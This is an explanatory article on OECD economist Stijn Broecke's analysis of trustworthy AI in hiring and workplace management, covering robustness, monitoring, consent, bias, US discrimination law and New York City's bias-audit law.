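# Stijn Broecke on trustworthy AI in the workplace and its ethical risks

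## Broecke's work at the OECD and what he means by trustworthy AI

Stijn Broecke is an economist at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), where 38 member countries compare policies and agree on common standards. Employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift CVs, assign tasks, monitor workers and judge their performance, and Broecke studies how this affects workers and the labour market. Much of his writing on the ethics of AI concerns labour market matching, the process by which workers find jobs and employers fill them, from the vacancy notice to the job offer.

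Broecke trained in development studies at Cambridge and in economics at Royal Holloway, and before the OECD he worked for Mozambique's health ministry, the British civil service and the African Development Bank, according to an OECD conference biography. Sources differ slightly on his present post. The German employment lawyer Burkard Göpfert (2026), in *How is AI impacting work and what might happen next?*, introduced him that June as a senior economist at the OECD's AI Observatory. A second OECD conference biography, which is undated, says he leads the future of work initiative in the Directorate for Employment, Labour and Social Affairs. The Observatory is an online hub that pools AI policy work from across the organisation, so the descriptions could both be true, or he may have changed posts, but in either case he can safely be called a senior economist at the OECD.

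### Who wrote what

Broecke is associated with several OECD publications on AI at work, but he wrote only some of them. The main one, *Artificial Intelligence and Labour Market Matching* (Broecke, 2023), draws on more than 200 reports and articles and on interviews with 23 people from employment services, online job boards and human resources. Two colleagues contributed material on employment services, but he is the only named author. (The catalogue IDEAS lists it as working paper 284, while the cover of the January 2023 version has 283.) At about the same time, he wrote a short essay, *AI and Work*, for the consultancy Capgemini.

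Broecke, Marguerita Lane and Morgan Williams wrote the 2023 report on the OECD's surveys of employers and workers about AI. Broecke also co-edited the OECD's *Employment Outlook* in 2019 and 2023.

The OECD paper that catalogues the ethical risks most fully is *Using Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2022), by Salvi del Pero, Wyckoff and Vourc'h. They thank Broecke as one of a dozen or so colleagues who gave inputs and comments, and he refers his readers to them for the wider discussion. The OECD's similarly titled *Using AI in the Workplace* (2024) is a policy paper with no individual author, but it relies on the surveys he helped to write up.

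The documents also differ in official standing. An OECD working paper presents its authors' views, and the OECD asks readers not to report them as the official position of the organisation or its members. The Secretary-General takes responsibility for the 2024 policy paper, but member countries may not share its views. The OECD AI Principles are the only one of these documents that governments have agreed to. Broecke's recommendations in the 2023 paper are therefore an economist's opinion and not OECD policy.

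### The OECD AI Principles

Ministers adopted the Principles in May 2019 as part of the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the first AI standard agreed between governments. A month later, the G20 drew its own AI principles from the text. An OECD recommendation has no legal force, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment, and others expect them to do their best to follow it.

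Trustworthy AI, as the OECD uses the phrase, is AI whose makers and users keep to five principles. Each of them raises questions at work, for example:

1. Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. When a firm brings in AI, do workers with disabilities get tools that help them, or only tools that screen them out?
2. Respect for human rights, democratic values and the rule of law, with fairness and privacy among them. May an employer infer an applicant's religion or sexual orientation from what she "likes" on Facebook?
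3. Transparency and explainability. Does a rejected applicant know that software ranked her, and can she find out why she came low?
4. Robustness, security and safety. Does the score from an automated video interview predict anything about how someone will do the job?
5. Accountability. If a tool shuts out qualified people, who must answer for it, the developer or the employer?

In November 2023, the OECD updated its definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the Principles cover generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. In May 2024, it added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that risks causing undue harm, and it moved risk management and the tracing of data and decisions under the accountability principle. Broecke's paper predates both revisions, so its categories follow the 2019 wording.

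Broecke uses the OECD's list to define trustworthiness rather than proposing his own definition. He looks for where hiring tools (software that advertises jobs to candidates, or screens, ranks or assesses them) fall short of that list.

### How he sorts the concerns about hiring tools

His headings are robustness; human rights, which he divides into dignity, fairness and privacy; and transparency and explainability.

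Broecke mostly uses the term "robustness" to ask whether AI tools measure anything worth measuring. A hiring tool should predict job performance, but firms are bad at recording it. He cites a finding that 86% of Fortune 500 executives admit their companies do not know who their high and low performers are. Many developers therefore train their tools on data that is easier to collect, such as who was hired in the past or how long those people stayed, though neither is a good measure of who did the job well. Tools that score candidates on facial expression and tone of voice have an even weaker basis, because people show anger or happiness in very different ways across cultures and situations. Microsoft has stopped offering emotion recognition in its products. Candidates also learn to trick the software. One interviewee told Broecke of applicants who add a fictitious PhD to their CV in white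 text, which the software reads but the recruiter does not see.

Broecke treats the complaint that automated selection dehumanises people as a matter of dignity. He reasons as a labour economist that dehumanisation matters in particular if it drives candidates away, because the employer then chooses from a smaller pool and matches get worse. Readers who think applicants deserve a human hearing whether or not they withdraw will find this argument thin. Fairness covers bias and discrimination, and privacy covers both the data that tools collect and what they infer from it. Transparency and explainability cover candidates not knowing that AI is assessing them, and outcomes that nobody can account for.

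Broecke leaves accountability to the closing pages, without a heading of its own, and writes there that the question "lurks" underneath many of the other concerns. Some tools keep learning from new data after they are sold, so a bias may come from how the developer built the tool or how the employer used it, and each can blame the other.

His scheme is narrower than the Principles. He gives inclusive growth no heading and leaves security and safety out of the fourth principle. That is reasonable in a paper about hiring, where a faulty tool rarely injures anyone. Salvi del Pero and colleagues are the better guide to what happens after someone gets the job, because they also cover physical safety, digital security and workers' control over their own work.

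### Why trustworthy tools might spread faster

Broecke begins with the potential benefits of AI. Recruitment is slow and expensive (one estimate for Britain is about £3,000 and 27.5 days per hire), and unemployment is higher when vacancies take longer to fill. In one experiment he cites, an algorithm overrode human screeners at random. The candidates it picked were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and get an offer, and they were more productive once hired. Another study estimated that unemployed people in Flanders could spend 20% less time out of work over 30 months if machine learning assigned them to training courses. He concedes that robust studies like the screening experiment are rare. He would take vendors' figures "with a grain of salt", since he could find no independent estimates of how well their products work. The evidence on work more broadly is self-reported, with four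 in five AI users telling the OECD that it had improved their performance.

Yet few organisations were using AI for matching when he wrote. In a 2020 survey, 12% of European public employment services said they used it, and 76% said they planned to. He says this is because many organisations lack the skills, usable data or willing managers, and because people distrust the technology. In a 2017 American survey, 76% said they would not want to apply for a job where a computer program made the hiring decisions.

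Some of that distrust is justified, given the defects he describes. He explains that an opaque or biased tool directly produces worse matches. It also keeps jobseekers away, gives recruiters a reason to ignore its recommendations, and makes employers fear lawsuits.

This part of the argument is dated. His adoption figures predate the spread of generative AI, and by March 2024 the OECD was describing AI as a technology likely to affect every occupation and sector. If employers adopt AI despite distrust, then distrust slows adoption less than he supposed.

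In the Capgemini essay, Broecke writes that privacy, bias, transparency and accountability are "not necessarily new" issues, but that advances in AI have made them worse. One interviewee reminded him that in the 1970s and 1980s employers had candidates' handwriting analysed for signs of personality, on little scientific evidence. Another claimed that a third of developers admit their "AI" is not really AI. Broecke concludes that it would be a mistake to treat AI entirely differently from older software or from ordinary recruitment. The main exception is tools that keep changing after they are sold, because testing them before they reach the market does not show whether they will stay reliable.

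Broecke's main policy claim follows from this. He argues that rules that make AI tools trustworthy can both protect applicants and encourage adoption, because bad tools and the fear of them hold adoption back. Governments had already endorsed a similar idea in the OECD Recommendation, which describes trustworthiness as a key factor in the adoption of AI. In the Capgemini essay, which is for business readers, he presents it as a matter of efficiency, because a biased tool may reject excellent but unconventional candidates before a recruiter knows they applied.

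### The dispute over the cost of regulation

Broecke reports the objection that rules cost money and frighten investors. He cites an estimate that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, caused a pronounced short-term fall in venture investment, and notes that critics expected the EU's AI Act, then a proposal, to reduce investment in AI. A managing director at a large consultancy told him that regulation "increases the fear factor" and that smaller organisations don't have time to work through the rules, so they tend to wait and see. A privacy director at a recruitment firm worried about American states each writing their own rules.

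Broecke answers that legal uncertainty also deters firms from buying AI tools. A company that cannot tell what the law will forbid risks fines and bad publicity with any tool it buys, so it may buy none. This is plausible, but it supports clear rules, not necessarily more rules. If each of the fifty states passed its own statute, employers could easily end up less certain than before.

He adds that users of AI want clear boundaries, a point that private employment services made to him repeatedly. Their view carries some weight because they would have to comply with the rules they are asking for. But they were mostly large international companies, and their trade association arranged the interviews. Large recruiters have compliance departments and may not mind rules that their smaller rivals struggle with. Broecke says he sought a range of views rather than a representative sample.

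His remaining reply, taken from the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa, is that companies stand to save money by using AI and can pay for compliance out of the savings. This is the weakest of the three replies, because earlier in the same paper he had found no independent estimates of those savings. And a firm that fills three vacancies a year saves very little with a screening tool but has to understand the same law as a firm that fills three thousand. The OECD policy paper of 2024 suggests targeted grants or subsidies to help smaller firms adopt trustworthy AI, which would address this problem better than telling them to use their savings.

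None of the replies is backed by a measurement. Broecke has an estimate that investment fell after a law came in, but none that adoption rose after one. The most useful numbers on the question are in his Capgemini essay. The OECD surveyed 2,053 employers in manufacturing and finance, and they named cost and a lack of skills as the main barriers to adopting AI, far ahead of government regulation. This weakens the claim that regulation is what holds AI back. It also weakens Broecke's own hope, since better rules will do little for a firm that cannot afford the software or has nobody to run it. The survey covered all kinds of AI in two industries, so the barriers to adopting hiring tools could be different.

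Protecting workers can be justified without the argument about adoption. For example, when Microsoft withdrew emotion recognition, employers had one fewer AI tool to use, but applicants were probably better off.

Laws on data protection, consumer protection and discrimination already apply to hiring tools in most countries, and Broecke warns against rushing to write new codes as if those laws did not exist. He thinks the first step is "looking at loopholes and ambiguities in existing legislation". One of his examples is the GDPR, which restricts decisions made by software alone but allows an exception when such a decision is necessary for entering into a contract. An employer with a large number of applications might argue that only software can read them all, and so avoid asking for consent. Salvi del Pero and colleagues emphasize enforcing existing law effectively, with new measures to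 fill remaining gaps. The two approaches are compatible, but a government short of money would have to choose between hiring inspectors and redrafting statutes. Broecke wrote in the Capgemini essay that voluntary standards such as the OECD AI Principles would have to guide the development and use of AI until binding rules arrived.

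## Monitoring, algorithmic management and workers' autonomy

After hiring workers, employers can keep collecting data about them and let software run much of their working day. Algorithmic management is the use of software, with or without AI, to do human managers' tasks, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. Critics often call all of this "surveillance", a word that covers several different harms. Workers lose privacy when an employer collects data about them or infers things they never disclosed. They come under pressure when they know the employer is watching. They lose autonomy when software directs their work or leaves less room for their own judgement.

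In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market*, a chapter of the OECD's 2023 *Employment Outlook*, Green, Salvi del Pero and Verhagen point out that the job of delivering food has barely changed in decades. Couriers used to take directions from a manager, but now an algorithm tells them where to deliver and how to get there, and uses anonymous customer reviews to decide whether they keep the work. To do this, the app has to track a courier's location, which reduces her privacy. She hurries because she knows that a slow delivery may bring a bad review. If she knows a better route, she takes it at her own risk.

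A rule that deals with one of these harms may do nothing about the others. If the platform deleted its location data every night, the courier would have more privacy, but she would be just as rushed and have no more say over her route.

### Broecke on monitoring

Broecke discusses monitoring only briefly in his 2023 paper on labour market matching, in a passage about the recruiters and employment service caseworkers who use AI tools. He notes that employers monitored their staff long before AI, but AI greatly expands what they can track. Citing the researcher Phoebe Moore, he warns that such monitoring can cause stress and anxiety, which may reduce workers' motivation and damage trust between them and their employer.

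Surveillance may also hurt employers. Broecke cites research that links it to more absences and a hostile atmosphere, and he thinks it could lower productivity in some circumstances, though he admits the evidence is not clear-cut. If he is right, employers have a selfish reason to limit surveillance, which fits his general argument that trustworthy AI is good for business. But this doesn't protect workers very well, because employers lose that reason where closer monitoring raises output, and workers there may be just as stressed.

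Workers also adapt to the software. Broecke describes how people on digital platforms work out what the algorithm rewards, share tips in online forums and use the rules to their own advantage. This gives them back a little control, but the higher scores their employer sees don't necessarily reflect better work.

Broecke's concerns about privacy include who owns the data, who can see them, and whether employers will use them for other purposes than the original one. The OECD lists workers' movements, heart rates, blood pressure and digital activities among the data that employers may collect. Some monitoring has good uses. Green and colleagues report that train drivers on the Beijing–Shanghai high-speed line wore caps with sensors that measured brain activity and set off an alarm if the driver fell asleep. The drivers would still want to know whether the railway keeps the readings, and whether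 a manager can look up their attention scores before deciding on a promotion.

Software can infer workers' most sensitive information without the employer asking for it. Broecke cites research that used Facebook "likes" to predict people's gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, religion and political views with high accuracy. In another study, 100 likes were enough to identify someone's skin colour, sexual orientation or political affiliation. Researchers have also used big data to estimate how likely women are to become pregnant. An employer could use any of these inferences to discriminate, and the victim would struggle to find out. Social media profiles may also be a poor guide to job performance, since another study Broecke cites found no correlation between the two.

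Broecke's discussion of autonomy is mostly about professional judgement. He warns that recruiters and caseworkers may lose some of their judgement to automated decision tools. As a system becomes more reliable and does more by itself, its users tend to lose track of the situation and become less able to take over when needed.

Broecke adds in a footnote that a loss of autonomy "need not necessarily be a bad thing". There is some evidence that it can reduce "technostress", the strain of working with technology, and the amount of information people have to handle. This seems right for some kinds of work. A driver in an unfamiliar city may be glad to let the satnav choose the route, but less so if her employer docks her pay for leaving it. Much depends on whether workers can overrule the software without being worse off. The relief also has a drawback that he describes in the main text, since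 a recruiter who relaxes because the tool is usually right is more likely to miss its mistakes.

### Why he doubts consent

One response to the loss of privacy is to ask people for permission. In 2020, Maryland banned facial recognition in job interviews unless the candidate signs a waiver. Broecke doubts that this kind of consent means much. He argues that asking for it only makes sense if people have a real choice, and applicants have less power than the firms they apply to. An applicant who refuses may lose her chance of the job. Even if refusing would do her no harm, she may sign because she believes it would.

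The same problem arises for people who already have jobs. Broecke cites the European Data Protection Board, which considers it "problematic" for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees, because employees are unlikely to give it freely. He also mentions that American lawmakers began only in 2012 to introduce bills to stop employers from asking applicants and workers for their personal social media passwords. Few people would probably give such a password to someone who had no power over them.

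Following Moore, Broecke suggests that collective bargaining could make consent more meaningful. A union can refuse on behalf of everyone, so no individual has to stand out. He recognises that this would help existing workers more than applicants, who usually have nobody to bargain for them.

He also separates what is lawful from what is right. An employer may be legally free to use posts that people have made public, but those people shared them for other purposes. A recruiter who looks at a profile can fairly argue that anyone who posts in public accepts that strangers will read it. That argument is weak when software infers a candidate's sexual orientation from a hundred likes, because she had no idea that she was disclosing it.

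If consent is so weak, workers need protections that don't depend on it. In 2024 the OECD suggested restricting what personal information employers may collect, infer and disclose, and setting clear boundaries on how much they may monitor. These limits would apply whatever workers had signed. The OECD also suggested a right to opt out of some uses of sensitive information, which workers' representatives could exercise for them. The role for representatives is the most useful part of that suggestion, because workers may be as afraid to opt out as to refuse consent.

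### What workers told the OECD

Broecke's main contribution to the evidence on these questions is the OECD survey in which employers named cost and a lack of skills as the main barriers to AI. The survey also covered 5,334 workers in the same two industries. The OECD conducted it in January and February 2022 in Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Pollsters telephoned managers at companies with at least 20 employees and found workers through online panels that pay people to answer surveys. Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023) reported the main findings in *The impact of AI on the workplace*.

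Some workers said that their employer's use of AI involved collecting data on them or their work. Most of these workers had concerns about it, according to the figures on the OECD's web page on AI and work:

| Workers who reported AI-related data collection | Finance | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|
| Felt more pressure to perform | 62% | 56% |
| Worried about their privacy | 62% | 51% |
| Worried that too much of their data was being collected | 58% | 54% |
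| Worried that the data would lead to decisions biased against them | 58% | 51% |

When the OECD asked about privacy, 24% of respondents strongly agreed that they worried about it, 32% somewhat agreed and 25% disagreed.

Workers who used AI were much more positive about what it did for their work. Four in five reported better performance, 63% said they enjoyed their jobs more, and slightly more than half said their mental health had improved. The worries can't be subtracted from these benefits to get a net result, because the questions about data went only to workers who had reported data collection, while the questions about performance went to AI users in general. The same worker can also report both a benefit and a worry, since she may perform better partly because she is under more pressure.

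The results on autonomy also seem positive. Green and colleagues report that 58% of AI users in finance and 59% in manufacturing had more control over the order of their tasks, while 20% and 21% had less. About three-quarters said AI had made them work faster. Lane and colleagues caution that a faster pace doesn't necessarily mean more stress, because it often came with more control.

Control over the order of tasks is a narrow measure of autonomy. An insurance clerk may be able to choose which claim to open first but have no say over what the software recommends. Losing control over task order was also more common among workers who said they were subject to algorithmic management. These workers were a relatively small group in 2022, so the averages mostly reflect people who use AI as a tool and are a poor guide to the effects of algorithmic management.

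There are other reasons to be cautious about the survey's findings. The most common uses of AI it recorded included fraud detection, data analysis and machine maintenance, which are very different from directing couriers or warehouse staff. The survey reached only people who were still employed after AI arrived, so it would have missed anyone who quit because they hated the monitoring. It also relied on self-reports, and respondents may not notice every effect or may credit AI with improvements that had other causes. It took place before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. In a separate survey of more than 10,000 workers in Japan, cited by Green and colleagues, AI adoption was associated with both higher job satisfaction and more stress, so a worker who says she enjoys her job more may still be worse off in other ways.

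### Training and consultation

Lane and colleagues found that workers had better outcomes where employers trained them or consulted them about AI. They describe this as an association. Training may help workers use the tools well, and consultation may lead employers to drop the worst ones. But employers who consult their staff may also be better employers in general, whose workers would have done better anyway.

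Broecke's 2023 paper gives an example of serious consultation. Pôle Emploi, the French public employment service, asked the workers likely to be affected by each AI project whether it was desirable as well as feasible. Desirability is the more important question here because workers who are asked only how to introduce a monitoring system can influence who sees the data or how often the system records them, but cannot easily say that they don't want the system.

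Many workers lack this kind of representation. In *Artificial intelligence and the labour market*, his introduction to the 2023 *Employment Outlook*, Broecke (2023) notes that union membership and collective agreement coverage have declined in many OECD countries. Unions and employers had signed only a few agreements on AI, and both lacked expertise in it. He adds that AI can itself increase the imbalance of power between the two sides.

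### More recent evidence

By 2025 the OECD had much better figures on how common algorithmic management is. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) draws on a survey of more than 6,000 firms in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm provided at least one algorithmic management tool. The share ranged from 76% in Italy to 81% in France across the four European countries, and it was lower in Japan.

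American firms also used far more of these tools. The survey covered 15, and 76% of American managers said their firm had ten or more of them. European firms most often had three to five, and Japanese firms most often had one. Some of this software contains no AI, so the figures don't measure how many workers are managed by an AI system. They do suggest that algorithmic management is no longer limited to delivery and ride-hailing platforms.

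Managers told Milanez and colleagues that the tools often improved the quality of their decisions and made their own jobs more satisfying. They also said that it was unclear who was accountable, that they could not easily follow the tools' logic, and that the tools did not adequately protect workers' health. The concern about health is especially credible because managers benefit from the software and have little reason to exaggerate its harms. The survey did not cover the workers managed with these tools, so it cannot show how much harm the managers were seeing.

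European politicians have similar worries. In September 2026, a committee of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly (PACE, 2026) adopted a draft resolution warning of excessive algorithmic management and intrusive monitoring. The draft draws on OECD evidence, so it is a sign of political concern more than a separate finding about workers' health.

The OECD surveyed employers and workers again in 2026, this time in 14 countries. *The employment impact of AI*, the resulting brief published in December, covers employment, hiring and job security but does not update the 2022 figures on pressure and privacy. Its findings still have some bearing on workers' consent to monitoring. Few firms said that AI had played a major role in job cuts, and most did not expect it to lead to cuts in the near future, but many workers were still worried about their jobs. People who fear for their jobs are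 unlikely to object to a new monitoring system, whether or not the fear is justified.

### Whether the harms outweigh the benefits

In his *Employment Outlook* chapter, Broecke writes that using AI to monitor or manage work can make people feel more fairly treated but puts their privacy and autonomy at risk. He warns against treating either result as inevitable, since much depends on policy. There is some evidence that AI can make people feel more fairly treated, as close to half of the AI users in the 2022 survey thought it had improved how fairly their manager treated them.

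The AI Now Institute, a New York research group critical of the technology industry, takes a harder line and holds that the harms of these systems outweigh the benefits. AI users' reports of better performance don't refute this, because they cover every use of AI at work, including tools that help engineers find faults in machines. The benefits of such tools don't justify using AI to count workers' toilet breaks.

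AI Now's position is strongest where the technology doesn't work. Broecke reports that the institute called the software company HireVue's facial and voice analysis "pseudoscience". If a system cannot measure what it is meant to, the worker gives up her privacy for nothing. Broecke is open to bans in such cases, and he mentions the Council of Europe's call to prohibit tools meant to detect workers' engagement from images of their faces.

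An objection to all monitoring is harder to defend. An alarm that wakes a train driver could save hundreds of lives, and it seems better to limit how the railway uses the data than to remove the alarm.

Most workplace monitoring falls between these cases, and weighing its total benefits against its total harms may be the wrong test. When a firm uses software to speed up its warehouse, the firm gets most of the extra output while the workers get most of the stress. Even if the gain is larger than the harm, the workers could still have a good reason to object unless they share in the gain or have a say in the pace.

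Broecke's position also depends on somebody enforcing the conditions. His own account gives reasons to doubt that workers can do it themselves, since they are in a poor position to refuse and many have no union. The law doesn't always protect them either. The OECD noted in 2024 that most American states put very few limits on the data that employers collect about workers. Where enforcement is weak, there is a practical case for banning some kinds of monitoring, even if a careful employer could use them well. A labour inspector can check for a camera above a workstation much more easily than she can find out whether the manager uses the footage fairly.

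## Bias and discrimination in hiring tools

A hiring tool can be inaccurate without being biased if it misjudges everyone equally, but in practice inaccuracy and bias often occur together. Broecke cites a 2018 study by Rhue that found facial recognition software consistently rated Black faces as angrier than white ones. An employer who used such software to screen out hostile candidates would learn little about which candidates were hostile and would reject more Black applicants.

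### Whether the tools measure the right thing

Broecke is especially doubtful about software that scores faces and voices in video interviews. He cites researchers at University College London who found that such software was worse than human observers at reading emotions, particularly when expressions were spontaneous rather than posed. Speech recognition struggles with dialects and non-native speakers, and face and voice tools may penalise people who are deaf or have had a stroke. Even an accurate reading might be useless. One interviewee wondered what a candidate's hand gestures could reveal about whether he would make a good project manager. Broecke also found little evidence that the way candidates play computer games reveals their intelligence or personality.

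Tools that analyse CVs have a different weakness, because many are trained on past hiring decisions rather than job performance. Suppose a firm's recruiters have always preferred confident talkers for sales jobs, although quieter people sell just as much. Software trained on the recruiters' choices will rate confident talkers higher, and its developer can truthfully report that it predicts hiring decisions very well.

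The best evidence in favour of hiring algorithms comes from an experiment in which one overrode a large company's human screeners in randomly chosen cases. Cowgill, who studied it, found that the people the algorithm picked did better in interviews and at work, and were 18% more likely to accept an offer. The interview result is partly circular, since the company had trained the algorithm to predict who would pass interviews. The productivity result is more convincing, and it counts against Broecke's criticism, because the algorithm learned from past hiring decisions and still found better workers. But the company had plenty of data, and Broecke points out that small firms hire too rarely to train a tool on their own records, so they have to buy one built on other companies' data, which may not suit them.

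### How bias gets in

Broecke describes several ways a tool can become biased unintentionally. One is that the training data may contain too few examples of some groups. One of his interviewees blamed this for the unreliability of facial recognition, and Raji and Buolamwini found that commercial face analysis systems made more errors on darker-skinned women.

Even plentiful data can reflect old prejudices. Amazon's hiring tool excluded women because the company had trained it on past hiring data, which came mostly from men.

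Developers may add biases when they decide what the software should predict. Pymetrics, a company that assesses candidates through games, asks each employer to identify its top performers and then looks for people like them. Ideally it uses sales figures rather than managers' ratings to measure performance. A developer who used the ratings would pass on any prejudices the managers had.

Other tools pick up bias as people use them. Chen and colleagues studied the CV search engines of Indeed, Monster and CareerBuilder and traced some of their gender bias to recruiters' clicks. If recruiters click on more men, the site shows them more men, which leads to more clicks on men.

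Advertising can produce bias even if nobody involved is prejudiced. Websites often auction advertising space, and young women are an expensive audience because many advertisers want to reach them. Lambrecht and Tucker tested a gender-neutral advert for jobs in science and technology. Fewer women than men saw it because the algorithm was optimised for the cheapest views. A woman who never sees the advert doesn't know she missed it, so she is unlikely to complain.

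Deleting sex and race from the data does not prevent discrimination when other variables stand in for them. In one of Broecke's examples, an employer found that commuting distance was the best single predictor of how long workers stayed, but it was also strongly associated with race. Hiring software that favoured short commutes would therefore favour some racial groups, even without any data on race. Another company found that being called Jared and having played lacrosse at high school were strong signs of success, though neither makes anyone better at a job. An employer who wanted to discriminate could choose such variables on purpose, and an outsider would struggle to prove it.

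### The four-fifths rule

American employers and developers often check for bias with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that flags possible discrimination when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If, for example, a tool shortlists 100 of 200 men and 30 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 30%. The ratio is 0.6, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The tool would have had to shortlist 40 women to reach it.

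The ratio alone does not show whether a tool discriminates. Under the federal guidelines, a smaller gap can still count against an employer and a larger one may not, depending on the circumstances. The ratio also does not measure whether the tool chooses good candidates, since software that picked names at random from a large pool would usually pass.

Broecke, citing Manish Raghavan of MIT, warns that employers sometimes cannot apply the rule because they have not recorded the trait in question or because a group is too small, as with people who have a particular disability. Suppose that five blind people apply for a job and half of the other applicants make the shortlist. If the tool shortlists one of the five, the ratio is 0.4, which fails the rule badly, but shortlisting one more raises it to 0.8, which passes.

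Many developers design their tools to satisfy the rule. One told Broecke about setting quotas for the share of recommended candidates from each group. Developers who don't know which group each candidate belongs to can instead train the software on artificial profiles that boost the chances of under-represented candidates. Quotas correct the ratio, but they don't make the software better at assessing the women it ranks.

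### Reducing bias

Broecke thinks it may be impossible to build a tool with no bias, so developers and regulators should concentrate on reducing bias. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology takes the same view. This seems right, but "less biased" needs a benchmark, and the natural one is the human recruiters who would otherwise do the work.

People often judge job applicants badly. Broecke cites research in which white interviewers sat farther away from Black applicants than from white ones and ended their interviews 25% sooner. Economists have sent employers fictitious applications that differ in a single trait, and have found discrimination against ethnic minorities, mothers, Muslims and people with disabilities, among others. Cowgill's algorithm also did better than people in this respect, increasing the hiring of women, racial minorities and graduates of less prestigious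 colleges.

Software can also expose human bias. An employer can run thousands of old CVs through a model and see which candidates it ranks highest, but cannot test a recruiter's intuition this way. A privacy director at a recruitment firm told Broecke that Amazon's tool was a good example, because the company tested it, discovered a bias it had not known about and dropped the tool. The director also credited Amazon with publishing the findings, but it is doubtful that Amazon did so, since the best-known press report called the tool "secret" in its headline.

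Even a tool that is less biased than the average recruiter could do more damage. Ajunwa argues that software spreads any bias further because it handles many applications quickly. Broecke also reports a fear of "monoculture", in which many employers rely on the same algorithm. Applicants whom it ranks low may get the same result wherever they apply, whereas one recruiter's dislike still leaves them free to try another company.

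Employers can lose good candidates this way, as Broecke told business readers in his Capgemini essay. In the working paper, he cites Fuller and colleagues, who argue that automated recruitment is a key reason why companies struggle to find staff while many "hidden workers" go unnoticed. This argument is strongest when the tool is wrong about the people it rejects. If commuting distance does predict who will stay, an employer who ignores it loses useful information about candidates.

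The studies Broecke cites disagree about whether reducing bias makes selection worse. Allred designed an algorithm to narrow racial gaps in selection by cognitive ability tests, and found that it made selection less valid. Li, Raymond and Bergman built a CV screener that gives extra credit to candidates whose quality is uncertain, who tend to come from groups the firm has rarely hired. It selected a more diverse group for interview, and more of them were good enough for a job offer. So employers will sometimes reduce bias out of self-interest, but applicants need legal protection where reducing it is against the employer's interest.

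### US discrimination law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids American employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers distinguish disparate treatment, which is intentional, from disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral harms one group more than others.

Neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact fits algorithms well. A rejected applicant would find it very hard to prove intent if the software had no data on her race. She could show disparate impact more easily, but the employer can defend a practice as a business necessity if it predicts how people will do in the job. Broecke cites the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who points out that this defence is close to circular, because developers build these models out of whatever correlates with the job. Commuting distance, for example, could pass as a business necessity. Kim would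 require the employer to show that neither the data nor the way the model was built biases the results.

A developer who finds that a tool ranks women too low may want to correct it, but some lawyers fear that correcting a model by group is itself disparate treatment. They cite the Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion test for firefighters because no Black candidate scored high enough for promotion. Firefighters who had passed sued, and the court agreed that the city had discriminated against them by race. Kim replies that New Haven acted after people had taken the test, whereas a developer can correct a model before using it on anyone. Her distinction is persuasive for a new tool, but it gives less protection to an employer whose tool keeps learning from recruiters' clicks and needs correcting while people are applying.

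The federal government has since turned against disparate impact. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel rejected the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces discrimination law at work (Knappenberger, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, 2026). The office would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer would only have to show that a practice was rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, a test nearly any hiring algorithm would meet.

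Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to withdraw the EEOC's decades-old guidelines on unintended discrimination in hiring later went to the White House for review. These are probably the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The Justice Department's opinion does not bind the courts, and applicants can still sue. But they can expect less help from the federal government, which makes city and state laws more important.

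### Bias audits in New York City

Because applicants can rarely detect bias for themselves, Broecke takes an interest in regular bias audits, which he compares to annual safety checks on boilers or cars. He thinks their effectiveness will depend on the answers to several questions:

- Is the developer or the employer responsible for the audit?
- Who carries it out, with what accreditation and how much independence?
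- What access does the auditor get to the developer's data and code?
- What standards apply, and how much freedom do the parties have to set their own?
- How much of the process is public?
- What happens if nobody carries out an audit, or if the audit finds bias?

New York City was the first to pass a law of this kind, and Broecke described it before it took effect in July 2023. Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 a day for later ones. The law sets no pass mark, however, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool.

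Few employers have published audits of their hiring tools. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 in 44 reports. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report estimates that more than 98% of these companies use applicant tracking software, which often includes AI. The search took hundreds of hours because they knew of no public register and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

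This does not prove that the other companies broke the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether their software counts as an automated tool under it. Broecke's list of questions doesn't cover this freedom, which may matter more than anything on the list, because an auditor's independence is irrelevant if the employer can conclude that it doesn't need an auditor.

High ratios in published audits can be misleading, because many audits lack data on applicants' sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues describe an earlier study by Wright and colleagues, who found 13 reports containing 386 ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. But Gerchick and colleagues show that tools could often fail the four-fifths rule once the missing people are taken into account. In another invented example, half of 200 men and 42 of 100 women make the shortlist, which gives a ratio of 0.84. Another 50 applicants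 did not state their sex, and none of them made the shortlist. If all 50 were women, the women's rate would fall to 28% and the ratio to 0.56.

Auditors of tools that score candidates have to report how many people in each group scored above the median. But an employer with thousands of applicants may interview only the top 5%, and two groups that are equally likely to score above the median can have very different chances of reaching the top 5%.

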